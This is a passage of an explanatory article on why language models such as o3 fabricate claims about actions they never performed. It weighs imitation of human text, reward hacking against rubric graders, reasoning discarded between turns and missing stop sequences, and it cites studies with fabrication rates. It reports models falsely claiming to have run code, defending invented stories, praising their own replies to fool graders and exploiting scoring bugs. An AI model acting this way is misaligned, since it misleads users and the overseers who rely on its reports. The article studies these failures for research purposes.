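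The Qwen model's invented output also differs from o3's claim about its MacBook. The Qwen model pretended while working on the problem, where pretending was useful. o3 had already given its answer when it told a user about the laptop, so the claim couldn't have helped it find one. For the mechanism to explain o3, the model would have had to carry the pretence over from its working to its account of that working. That is plausible, since a model that has just written a program and its output has the same text in front of it as a person who truthfully reports running the program.

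### Graders that see only the reply

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers may use another language model as a grader and give it a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. If the grader can read the reply but can't see what the model did, a false claim about those actions may earn points directly.

Suppose the rubric rewards verified results. The reply "I estimate 1.8 seconds, but I haven't run the code" gets 6 points out of 10, and "I ran it, and it took 1.8 seconds" gets 8. (These numbers are also invented.) If the grader never checks whether the code was run, a false claim to have run it gains 2 points. If the grader checks the tool log in a fraction q of cases and gives 0 to every false claim it finds, the false claim averages 8(1 − q) points, which beats the honest reply as long as q is below 25%. If a false claim scores −10 when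 the grader finds it, the average is 8 − 18q, and the honest reply scores higher once the grader checks more than one reply in nine.

Graders miss faults that are much easier to find than a fabricated action. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had a large language model judge programs by reading them without running them. The judge approved 60.56% of one model's answers that were not valid Python, mostly because of a stray closing bracket, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones. Fetanat could not establish why the model's code was so damaged, and does not attribute it to training that exploited the judge. But a grader that overlooks a stray bracket in the code it is reading has little chance of noticing that a test mentioned in the reply was never run.

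Training can make the problem worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong grader, then checked the grades against three even stronger models. On medical questions with the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrong decisions, the grader treated something missing from the reply as present.

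A model can also learn to tell the grader that its reply is good. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the typical ways models exploit rubrics. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example, in which they asked a small model for a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that its reply was at least 7,000 words long, that its argument was factual and that "The response meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave this reply full marks, but gave 0.648 out of 1 to another model that wrote out actual formulas.

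By that stage of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's replies for this kind of language. When the researchers told the same grader not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. These claims falsely described the reply itself, so the grader could have checked them. A grader should be even less likely to catch a false claim about an action outside the reply, but nobody has shown that o3's training rewarded such a claim.

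### The reply to the improvisation argument

One reader of Mowshowitz's post had described o3's claim about a "weekend" of reading as improvisation, partly because the model gained nothing from it. Another commenter was surprised that people were still defending o3 as confused, and argued that a model that had successfully exploited rubrics graded by other models during outcome-based reinforcement learning would do exactly what o3 did, including making the weekend claims.

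The argument is stronger than it may first appear. Unlike a user, a grader in training isn't waiting for anything, so a claim to have spent the weekend reading the documents might raise a reply's score if the rubric rewards careful study. Wang and colleagues' example shows that the claim doesn't have to convince a sensible person.

The commenter also pointed to tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which o3 openly exploited the scoring, with remarks such as "the cheating way". The commenter thought o3 was so open because it had got away with cheating many times in training. METR's staff took a long time to find the cases, so a developer training models on a much larger scale could easily have missed similar ones.

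METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task. The models recognized that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when METR asked. In the MacBook case, by contrast, o3 defended its story when the user objected. Exploiting a scoring bug also brings an obvious reward, while a claim about a laptop is rewarded only if a grader likes it.

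Another reader suggested a less direct connection, which they found plausible but not wholly convincing. A model that keeps finding shortcuts in training might develop a general tendency to do whatever looks good by the measure at hand. In conversation, it could then add authoritative details to make its answers more convincing. OpenAI has reported that a model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini found two shortcuts that worked in nearly all its training environments. OpenAI has also found that o3 reasoned more about how it would be rewarded and graded as its reinforcement learning went on.

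The rubric argument is weakened by the fact that its author already knew how o3 behaved. It is easy to say "exactly this" afterwards, and a model trained against rubrics might equally have learned to sound cautious or to cite more sources. OpenAI hasn't published the rubrics it used for o3, if it used any. A capable grader that knew it was reading an AI's reply might also have found the claim of a weekend spent reading absurd and marked it down. The argument shows that a claim can be useless to the user without necessarily being innocent improvisation, but it doesn't show that o3's claims were ever rewarded.

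### Tools in training, none in the test

Reward could have produced false claims even if every such claim was true during training. The released o3 was very probably trained with its Python tool, but Transluce tested it without the tool. In training, a successful attempt at a timing question would contain a tool call, the tool's output, and then a sentence such as "I ran it, and it took 1.8 seconds". Rewarding that attempt makes both the tool call and the report more probable. When the tool is missing, the model may write the report without making the call.

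On this account, training could produce fabrications even if a grader had checked every claim against the log and found nothing wrong, because the training rarely or never included a conversation in which the tool was missing and the right reply was to say so. The remedy would be to switch off the tools in some training tasks and reward the model for saying they are unavailable.

One of Transluce's dialogues fits this account well. o3 had no Python interpreter (the program that executes Python code), but it replied as if it had run code and gave the user invented output. A model that had worked with OpenAI's sandbox, the isolated environment in which its Python tool runs, would have received output like this after each of its calls. The dialogue could therefore reflect o3's training with tools.

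The MacBook still looks like a detail from human text, because practice with the sandbox would not teach a model to mention a laptop. So the two fabrications may have different origins, even though the same model produced both in the same set of tests and both concern code that never ran.

The interpreter dialogue isn't conclusive either. People often paste program output into forum posts and tutorials, so a model can learn to imitate it in pretraining. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math learned its habit this way, from worked solutions that mixed mathematics with code. Checking details such as the Python version and folder names in o3's invented output might help. If they matched OpenAI's sandbox rather than the ones common on forums, the inventions would more likely come from o3's training with tools.

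The change from tools to no tools also does not easily explain the false claims of other reasoning models. Transluce found such claims from o1 and o3-mini, which probably had less practice with tools than o3. If they had little or none, something else must have caused their fabrications.

### Habits that the score ignores

A reward can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so each of these mechanisms can only start once the model has fabricated something. Human text is the most likely source of those first fabrications. If fabricated claims then score the same as other replies, reinforcement learning doesn't systematically remove them, and a habit from pretraining can persist through a very large amount of training. This could explain o3's claims about a laptop.

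Training may even strengthen a behaviour that has no effect on the reward. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards, and the share of answers with Python still rose, to as much as 95.6%. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they attribute this to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. Clipping favoured whatever the model already did often, and when they removed it, random rewards no longer reliably increased that share. They warn that the effect depends heavily on the model, so it may not apply to o3, whose training algorithm OpenAI hasn't described in such detail.

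The model that praised its own replies shows how much training before reinforcement learning can matter. Wang and colleagues first trained it to copy finished answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. They trained a second version on answers it wrote itself, teaching it to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the same kind of rubric and the same grader. The keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's replies but only 1.7% of the second's.

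## The view that discarded reasoning leaves the model guessing about its past

The imitation and reward explanations trace fabricated actions to training, while the missing-record explanation traces them to the software, which deletes the model's hidden reasoning between turns. Transluce suggested that the deletion contributes to o3's fabrications and to the way o3 defends them.

### What the model can read in the second turn

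Suppose someone asks o3 which of two mortgages is cheaper. The model's context, meaning all the text it can currently read, holds the developer's instructions, a description of any tools, and the question. The model writes several hundred words of reasoning, which it can reread as it goes, and then a one-line answer saying that the second mortgage saves about £4,100. When the turn ends, the software removes the reasoning from the context. If the user then asks how the model worked that out, it can read its answer but none of the arithmetic.

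| Text | Can the model read it while writing the first answer? | Can the model read it while answering the follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and list of tools | Yes | Yes |
| First question | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning behind the first answer | Yes | No |
| Tool calls and observations, if any | Yes | Usually |
| First answer | Up to the current word | Yes |
| Follow-up question | No | Yes |

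The model writes new reasoning before it answers the follow-up, but this can only reconstruct the old reasoning from what remains.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for developers written soon after o3's release, explains that the model's reasoning is discarded after each turn while the visible text carries over. If a developer's program sends the old reasoning back, OpenAI's system ignores it. In *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes documentation that gives the same rule for o1. So the explanation could apply to other reasoning models that made false claims in Transluce's tests.

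The deleted reasoning can be most of what the model wrote. In one example from the guide, OpenAI asked o4-mini for a joke. The model produced 148 tokens, 128 of them reasoning, so only 20 would remain in the next turn.

In symbols, call the user's question u, the reasoning r, the answer a and the follow-up question q. The model first writes r with probability p(r | u) and then a with probability p(a | u, r). In the second turn it writes from p( · | u, a, q), where r no longer appears. The best it can do is to work backwards:

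p(r | u, a) ∝ p(r | u) × p(a | u, r).

Many different lines of reasoning could have led to an answer that is just a number, but only one account of the reasoning is likely if the answer sets out the whole calculation.

Even a good guess will then often be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives 100 answers that look alike, 60 of which it double-checked in its reasoning and 40 of which it wrote after a single pass. Each user asks whether it double-checked. If the model always gives the more probable account, it will say yes every time and be wrong 40 times. If it says yes at random in 60% of the conversations, it will on average falsely claim a check in 24 and falsely deny one in another 24. These false answers are confabulations, since the model can give them without trying to deceive anyone.

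A model that guesses at random about its past should sometimes deny work it did, as well as claim work it didn't do. Nearly all the complaints about o3 are that it claims too much. That may be partly because users don't notice when a model understates its work. But if a careful count found the same imbalance, something else would have to be biasing the guesses toward overclaiming, and both human text and reward could do that.

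The guess should also depend on which tools the model has. If it has had no code tool in the conversation, it can't have run code there, however much of its reasoning is missing, and a well-informed guess would put the probability that it did at about zero. Discarded reasoning therefore explains "I double-checked the sum" better than "I timed it on my laptop".

### The prime number and the log file

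In Transluce's prime-number dialogue, a user asked o3 for a prime number. o3 gave a number and claimed to have tested it. When the user found that it was divisible by 3, o3 said it had mistyped the number and couldn't recover the real one because it had closed the Python interpreter.

Missing reasoning explains little about the claimed test. o3 had no code tool, so its reasoning could not have included running a program, whether or not the software had deleted that reasoning. At most, o3 might have done some checks in words and later described them as something more formal. But even a basic check done properly would have ruled this number out, because adding up its digits shows that it is divisible by 3.

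The mistyping excuse fits this view much better. By then o3's context contained its own claim that the number had passed a test and the user's evidence that the number wasn't prime. The reasoning that could have shown there had been no test was gone. Someone who believed both the claim and the evidence would conclude that the number had changed between the test and the reply, and a typing error is the usual cause. The excuse also shows how one false claim makes the next more likely, since o3 would have had nothing to explain if it hadn't claimed a test.

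Discarded reasoning may partly explain o3's claim that it had closed the interpreter. o3 couldn't access the reasoning it had generated before its first answer, because the software had deleted it. People who can't get back to a result have often closed the program that produced it, so the claim may have been a false explanation for a real inability. But there had never been an interpreter, and the missing reasoning doesn't explain why one appeared in o3's answer.

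In the log-file dialogue, a user asked o3 to analyse a log file. o3 answered as if it had run the analysis in Python and kept saying so when questioned, then suddenly admitted that it had no Python tool. The software had not restored any of its earlier reasoning, and the only new text was the rest of the argument with the user. Since o3 could give the honest answer without that reasoning, it is hard to blame the missing reasoning for the earlier denials.

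A supporter could reply that absence is harder to notice than presence. A context without a Python tool may contain no statement that the tool is missing, while o3's context contained several of its own statements that it had used Python. Repeated questions could eventually have outweighed those statements. If o3 couldn't read its earlier reasoning, its admission that it made everything up was also a guess, though a correct one. A user who pressed hard enough might get the same admission from a model that had run the code.

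### False claims with the reasoning still in view

The missing-record explanation can't directly account for a false claim in the first answer, because the model can still read all of its reasoning when it writes that answer. o3's claim that it phoned the café is probably an example. The user quoted in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* was only looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, so o3 seems to have mentioned the calls unprompted when it recommended the café.

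In the scholarship case from the same post, by contrast, o3 did have to guess. It told the user that about a third of alternate candidates receive the award, and the user then asked for sources. By then o3 had lost its reasoning about the figure, including any note of where the figure came from. It gave private chats and in-person conversations as its sources, which were poor guesses.

Halstead and Westover provide the clearest counterexample. In a single message, they gave o3-mini a short program that factors 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another, told it to carry out every step, and asked it to state at the end whether it had skipped any. There are about 2,500 divisors to try. The model consistently failed to find the factors, 1,861 and 3,407, but it frequently assured the user that it had skipped nothing. It gave this assurance in the same turn as the calculation, with its reasoning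 still available.

The best reply is that deleting the reasoning during training may teach the model to fabricate. According to OpenAI's guide, the company trains its models to produce the best output without access to their reasoning from earlier turns. If that training included questions about earlier work, the model would have had to describe work it could no longer read. It might have learned to give a standard account of careful work without consulting its reasoning, and to do so even when the reasoning is available. This is possible, but it makes the missing-record explanation a version of the reward explanation, because the scoring would have determined which accounts the model learned to give.

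### Why the model doesn't say that it can't remember

A model that can't read its earlier reasoning doesn't have to invent it. It could report that the reasoning is unavailable, or describe how it would normally solve such a problem and make clear that this is a reconstruction. The explanation therefore has to account for why o3 did neither.

One possible reason is that the software leaves no mark where the reasoning was, so the model reads a conversation in which the assistant apparently answered at once. Some patients with memory disorders similarly don't know that they have forgotten anything. Another possible reason is that the honest answer, "I don't know how I got that", is rare in human writing, because someone who has just worked out a figure can nearly always say how. Both reasons are plausible, but the second relies on imitation. Together they would mean that o3 invents something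 when the record of its reasoning is missing, and that what it invents comes from human text.

Deleting the reasoning also usually leaves the most useful evidence in place. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how Claude models reason, gives an example in which Claude looks up the weather in Paris and the user then sends another message. On older Claude models, the software then removes the reasoning but keeps the tool call and its result. The model can therefore look for a tool call and, if it finds none, conclude that it never looked anything up.

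For the same reason, missing reasoning does not explain well why the agent in Apollo's test denied having raised a helper agent's computing quota. Raising the quota was an action in its environment, so a record of it would normally have stayed in the agent's context even if the reasoning behind it had been discarded.

The released o3 may be a harder case, because it could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought. If ChatGPT deleted those tool calls along with the surrounding reasoning, a real web search would have left as little trace in the next turn as an invented one. o3 could then have learned that a tool call might have happened even if the history doesn't show it. In that case, "I ran it earlier" would have been a reasonable guess in ChatGPT, and o3 might have carried the guess over to Transluce's tests, where it had no code tool.

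### Chat models don't have a written record either

A chat model such as GPT-4o doesn't write hidden reasoning, so it has none to consult when a user asks how it got a figure. If the lack of a written record were enough to cause fabricated actions, chat models should produce as many of them as reasoning models do, but they produced fewer in Transluce's tests.

A supporter can answer that chat models show more of their work in their answers. When GPT-4o compares two mortgages, it usually prints the sums, so they are still in the conversation when the user asks about them. A reasoning model does the sums in text that is then discarded, and may print only the result. An easy way to test whether this matters would be to check whether a chat model gives worse accounts of its method after answering with only a number, and whether a reasoning model gives better ones after showing its working in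 the answer.

There is also a more technical answer. These networks process text from left to right, and the internal activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ).

When a chat model rereads the conversation in the second turn, the text before its first answer is unchanged, so its activity over that answer is the same as when it wrote it, apart from rounding errors. Anything the network worked out but didn't write down is available again, at least in principle. A reasoning model wrote its first answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Once that reasoning is removed, the model's activity over the answer changes, and it reads the answer much as it would read somebody else's.

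So a chat model loses nothing between turns, even though it never had a written record of its reasoning, while a reasoning model loses the record it had. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that chat models use their internal activity to describe their own work accurately. They may just be less inclined to claim that they did any work.

### How developers handle earlier reasoning now

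Developers had practical reasons to delete reasoning, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and long chains of thought fill that space quickly. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, as it stood in October 2025, said the company's system automatically removed earlier reasoning, which left more room for the conversation.

The rule was always different for tool calls. When a model calls a tool and then continues with the result, OpenAI and Anthropic both count this as one turn, however many calls it includes. Anthropic requires developers to send the reasoning back unchanged with the tool's result. OpenAI recommended the same for o3 and reported that keeping the reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

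Many programs didn't follow these rules. Willison (2025) quotes a statement that users' programs often failed to preserve the earlier reasoning of M2, an openly released model from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to the statement, the problem came from OpenAI's widely used older interface, Chat Completions, which had no way to send reasoning back, but many programs built on Anthropic's interface left it out too. An agent in such a set-up can lose its reasoning 50 times in a task with 50 tool calls.

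The main developers have since changed what happens to reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described the old rule in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to its *Changelog*, and *Using GPT-5.6* says the new models read the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. OpenAI lists the same feature for GPT-6. Anthropic made the change model by model.

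| Models | Can the model read reasoning from earlier turns by default? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6, including o1 and o3 | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | No |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Yes |
| Open models such as gpt-oss and MiniMax M2 | Depends on the software that runs them |

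Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss, so whoever hosts it decides what happens to its reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks hosts to return the reasoning as a separate part of each message. The hosting program vLLM now keeps gpt-oss's reasoning between turns if the calling program sends it back, according to an apparently automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations*. The answer also mentions a bug, since fixed, that had dropped reasoning twice.

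Even current models can lose their reasoning. OpenAI removes it when a conversation moves to a different family of models or to a less capable one, partly so that competitors can't use it to train their own models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before that point. On recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, editing the earlier conversation can make a request fail. After a switch to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, Claude answers without it. The switch is sometimes automatic, as when one Claude model refuses a request and another, which can't read the first one's reasoning, takes over. A user who then asks how "you" reached an earlier answer may be asking a model that didn't write it.

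These changes make the missing-record explanation less relevant to current models, at least in an ordinary conversation with a single model. If lost reasoning was the main cause, false claims about earlier turns should have fallen noticeably between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But the two models differ in other ways, so even a large fall would be hard to attribute to the new default.

### The experiment that Transluce proposed

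Transluce proposed testing models with and without their earlier reasoning, but nobody seems to have published such a test. OpenAI's SWE-bench figure comes from a comparison of this type, but it concerns reasoning within a single turn. It also measures how well the model solved problems, not whether it described its work truthfully.

In April 2025, outsiders could not have run the test on o3 through OpenAI's interface, because it ignored earlier reasoning even when they sent it. The test is much easier to run on GPT-5.6. A researcher can let the model answer a question once, then continue the conversation in two branches, using a setting that keeps the earlier reasoning in one and hides it in the other. Each response includes the setting used. The branches would share the same model, first answer and follow-up question, so a consistent difference between them would have to come from the reasoning.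 With about 300 conversations in each branch, the researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false claims from 30% to 20%.

The follow-up questions should cover both the model's actions and its reasoning. A researcher can use the log of tool calls to check whether the model ran code or opened a page, but needs the reasoning itself to check whether it went over a sum twice. OpenAI doesn't show the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic shows at most a summary written by a different model. Questions about reasoning would be better tested on an open model such as gpt-oss, whose chain of thought can be read by anyone running it.

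If lost reasoning is the main cause, both kinds of false claim should become much rarer in the branch that keeps the reasoning. If imitation or reward is the main cause, a model without a code tool should keep claiming to have run code in both branches. Keeping the reasoning might also produce more false claims. The Qwen model that wrote Python and made up the output did so in its reasoning, and a model that can reread such reasoning has what looks like evidence that the code ran.

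A third branch would be easy to add. The researcher could hide the reasoning but include a sentence stating that the model reasoned before answering and can no longer see that text. If this sentence alone led the model to answer "I don't know" when asked how it reached its answer, the main problem would be that nothing in the context shows that the reasoning is missing, and developers could reduce that problem without keeping the reasoning.

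## What base models and ordinary chat models do

If models learn to fabricate actions from human text, they should do it before any reinforcement learning on reasoning. Base models provide the clearest test. Chat models are easier to study, but developers have also trained them on human preferences, and that training could itself have taught them to fabricate actions.

### Why a model writes its own observations

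Many tool-using agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). They used PaLM-540B, a base model from Google, mostly without further training. They put worked examples in front of each question, six for questions that needed several Wikipedia lookups and three for fact-checking. People wrote these examples as sequences of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought might be "I need to search x", the action would search Wikipedia for x, and the observation would be the first five sentences of the article.

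The software is meant to supply the observations. But a base model continues the document, and in every example an observation immediately follows an action. After the model writes an action, the most probable continuation is therefore the word "Observation", followed by something that looks like an encyclopedia entry. If nothing interrupts the model, it will go on to write a thought about the invented entry, more actions and observations, and a final answer, even though no search was run.

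Let c be the text so far and a the action. Wikipedia would return one particular text, o*, but the model only has a probability distribution p(o | c, a) over the texts that might come next. If it keeps writing, a sample from this distribution replaces o*, and everything after that depends on the sample. The sample may be accurate if the model memorised the article in pretraining, but the transcript looks the same whether or not it is.

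Programmers prevent this with a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the software halt the model. *ReAct Prompting* (2023), Yao's code for the method, halts the model when it is about to write "Observation 1:", runs the search, pastes in the real result and has the model continue from "Thought 2:", for up to seven rounds. In a text game about household chores, the code halts the model at every line break, so the model can't write more than one line before the game responds.

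PaLM invented much less when it was given real observations. Yao and colleagues read 200 of its attempts at the Wikipedia questions, half with the search tool and half without. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without the tool and none of those with it. The zero is partly due to the software, which gave the model no chance to write an observation itself.

So pretraining is enough to make a model write the results of searches that nobody ran. This supports the inheritance explanation only weakly, because the prompt had shown PaLM exactly what to imitate, while o3 invented its MacBook unaided. Also, a base model that fills in an observation is completing both sides of a document, not telling a user that it searched for something.

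### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often base models claim to have run code or checked a source. One difficulty is deciding which claims count as fabricated. A base model given the start of a forum thread about slow code may well write "I timed the function on my laptop." That is a good prediction of what a forum user would write, so it would be odd to call it a false claim by the model. It is a fabricated action only if the document presents the speaker as an AI assistant that cannot run code.

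So it is nearly obvious that base models can produce such sentences. The inheritance explanation also requires that they do so fairly often when writing an assistant's lines.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, though nothing executed the code. Shao and colleagues treat this habit as learned in pretraining. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how often base models fabricate actions, but the model wrote the code while working out an answer, and nobody has reported what it says when a user asks whether the code ran.

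The habit also varies a lot between model families. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Llama model almost never used code on two sets of reasoning puzzles, before or after reinforcement learning. The few exceptions probably came from puzzles that asked for the answer in a code block. Shao and colleagues likewise found that models from the same family responded similarly to the training schemes they tested, and suspect that similar pretraining data is the reason.

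The differences between model families fit the idea that the habit comes from pretraining text, since each company assembles its own. To confirm this, someone would have to count the worked solutions in that text that mix mathematics with code. Outsiders can do this for OLMo, a family of models with open training data, but not for Qwen. Shao and colleagues hope that researchers will use OLMo to trace where such behaviours come from.

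### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Even a direct measurement would be hard to interpret for a recent base model, because its pretraining text probably includes conversations with chatbots. For example, some base models refuse harmful requests, which many researchers had assumed models learn to do only in later training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused, on average, 48% of 100 harmful requests, each written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

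Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their refusals often read like a chat model's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before then. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralising explanations.

The models also differed internally. In Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that controlled refusal in both the base model and the chat model. When they removed it from the base model, refusals almost disappeared. The same procedure didn't work on the LLaMA base model. One possible reason is that the newer models had already learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, and later training only had to strengthen that behavior. The researchers are cautious about this explanation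 because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and because they had only one model from before ChatGPT.

Commenters on the post also objected that much of the text some base models learn to predict is not what people wrote on the internet. Qwen2, the generation after the one tested, learned partly from text written by earlier Qwen models and from a collection of instructions with answers. Google had also filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text.

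Chatbot text in the training data makes the source of a fabricated action hard to identify. If a recent base model writes an assistant's reply that claims to have run a program, it could be imitating a programmer, an agent with tools, or another model that made a false claim. Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python is similarly hard to trace, because it could come from solutions that other models wrote.

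An older base model avoids most of this confusion, but the wording of the prompt matters even more. One commenter tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". With an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were just statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. If an introduction can change the refusal rate this much, a single figure for how often base models fabricate actions wouldn't mean much. A useful study would have to try many introductions, including some that explicitly state that the assistant has no tools.

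### Thirteen models in one tool loop

There is much more evidence about chat models. They also write their own observations if nothing stops them. Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in an online course, shows this with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The instructions described a weather tool and called the observation "the source of truth". Asked about London, the model wrote a correct request for the weather, then wrote the observation itself (partly cloudy, 12°C) and repeated it as the final answer. When generation was set to stop before "Observation:", the course's toy weather function supplied the result, "sunny with low temperatures", and the model reported that.

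Llama had a description of the format but no complete worked example to copy, so its situation is closer to a real assistant's than PaLM's was. However, this is a single demonstration and doesn't show how often models do this.

The largest set of figures comes from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, in which Gurram ran 13 models in a ReAct loop with no stop sequence and with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. The fabrication figures cover all the runs in an experiment on errors, whether the final answer was right or wrong. In that experiment, the software changed one detail of the model's first tool call, for example by requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. This change can't explain the fabrications, because the software could only change a call that the model had made, and in the fabricated runs no tool had returned anything.

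| Model | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 70% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18% |
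| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% |

These are minimum figures. Gurram identified fabrications with a fixed rule that rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed about a third of the fabrications found by a language model grading the same answers. By the language model's grading, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in 65.5% of its runs.

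Of the 13 models, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason at length before answering, and the other 11 are chat models. Seven of those 11 fabricated results more often than o3-mini did. One of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, dates from well before OpenAI's first reasoning model. So a model doesn't need reinforcement learning on reasoning to report the result of an action that never happened. Transluce's tests support this, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also made false claims, though less often than the reasoning models.

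The table is weak evidence about whether reasoning models are better or worse in general. The 8% for o3-mini is four runs out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Even the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o, which had no fabrications in 50 runs, could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.12).

We also can't infer much about the effect of pretraining text from these rates. The three Qwen2.5 models come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same text, yet their rates were 0%, 6.5% and 17%, with the smallest model at 6.5%. If models learn to fabricate actions from pretraining text, something else determines how often they do it.

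### A missing stop sequence

In Gurram's test, the software was much of the cause. In nearly all the proprietary models' runs without a tool call, the software accepted a final answer that the model had written together with the action. Either a stop sequence after the action or a rule rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action would have prevented this.

This makes the fabrications milder than o3's. The models had at least requested the weather or the appointment in roughly the right format, and a better program would have carried out the request. Writing down what a tool is expected to return is also quite different from claiming to own a laptop. But the result is just as bad for the user, because the model may tell them that an appointment exists when nobody has booked it.

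The overall rate also combines how often a model fails to wait for the tool with what it then writes. GPT-4.1-mini made no tool call in 30 of its 200 runs, and the grader found an invented result in 28 of those. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 runs but invented a result in only 29. With a working stop sequence, both models would probably fabricate far less, and the difference between them would be hard to see.

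GPT-4o had no stop sequence either, and it called a tool in all 50 of its runs. Later training can evidently teach a model to wait, even though pretraining would lead it to continue the document. GPT-4o did worse in a smaller test with questions about code, data and the web, where it gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 8.8% of 80 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 23.8%. Gurram repeated that test with real tools, including a search engine and a Python interpreter, and the average rate over four OpenAI models barely changed (11.6%, against 13.8% with simulated tools). So the simulated tools probably didn't cause the fabrications.

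A smaller experiment tested whether models claim to have used tools when they haven't, and its ranking differs again. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes tests of five models, with and without tools, on questions such as the current weather in Tokyo. Llama 3.1 8B made no false claims. In Gurram's test, Hermes 3, which another developer built from the same Llama 3.1, had the highest rate of all. The two models share their pretraining, so the gap must come from later training, the software or the questions. No one has run the comparison needed to identify the cause.

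Qwen3, the model named in the post's title, is a reasoning model that invented a stock-price tool in its chain of thought, wrote that the tool was available, and quoted Apple's shares at $193.67. But Llama 4 Scout, a chat model, had the same overall rate of false claims (16.7%). Each condition had only six to 14 trials, so 16.7% may mean a single case. The post is therefore useful for its examples but not for comparing models.

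In all these tests, the model never received a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) instead studies models that make a valid call but get back nothing they can use.

### Invented childhoods

A model can also invent a personal past, which forgetting to wait for a tool can't explain. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied how a model responds when a user describes something they have lived through and asks it to reply in kind. In about 39% of turns, the model invented a past of its own, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent break-up. Chen also quotes invented claims about past work, such as having volunteered on a crisis line for young people, which are fabricated actions in the full sense.

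How often the model invented a past depended heavily on what the user wrote. In an earlier attempt, Chen used messages that invited the model to let the user rely on it, and found almost no invented past. Only messages that invited an exchange of experiences produced it. Similarly, people may well mention their own divorce when a friend describes one, but usually not when a friend says "I don't know what I'd do without you."

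The model could have been playing a role its instructions had set up, so Chen also tried a plain assistant prompt. The rate fell to 22%, so the instructions contributed but weren't the whole cause. Adding an instruction not to claim a personal past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule of the same kind had no such effect, so the drop came from the instruction's content and not merely from adding a rule.

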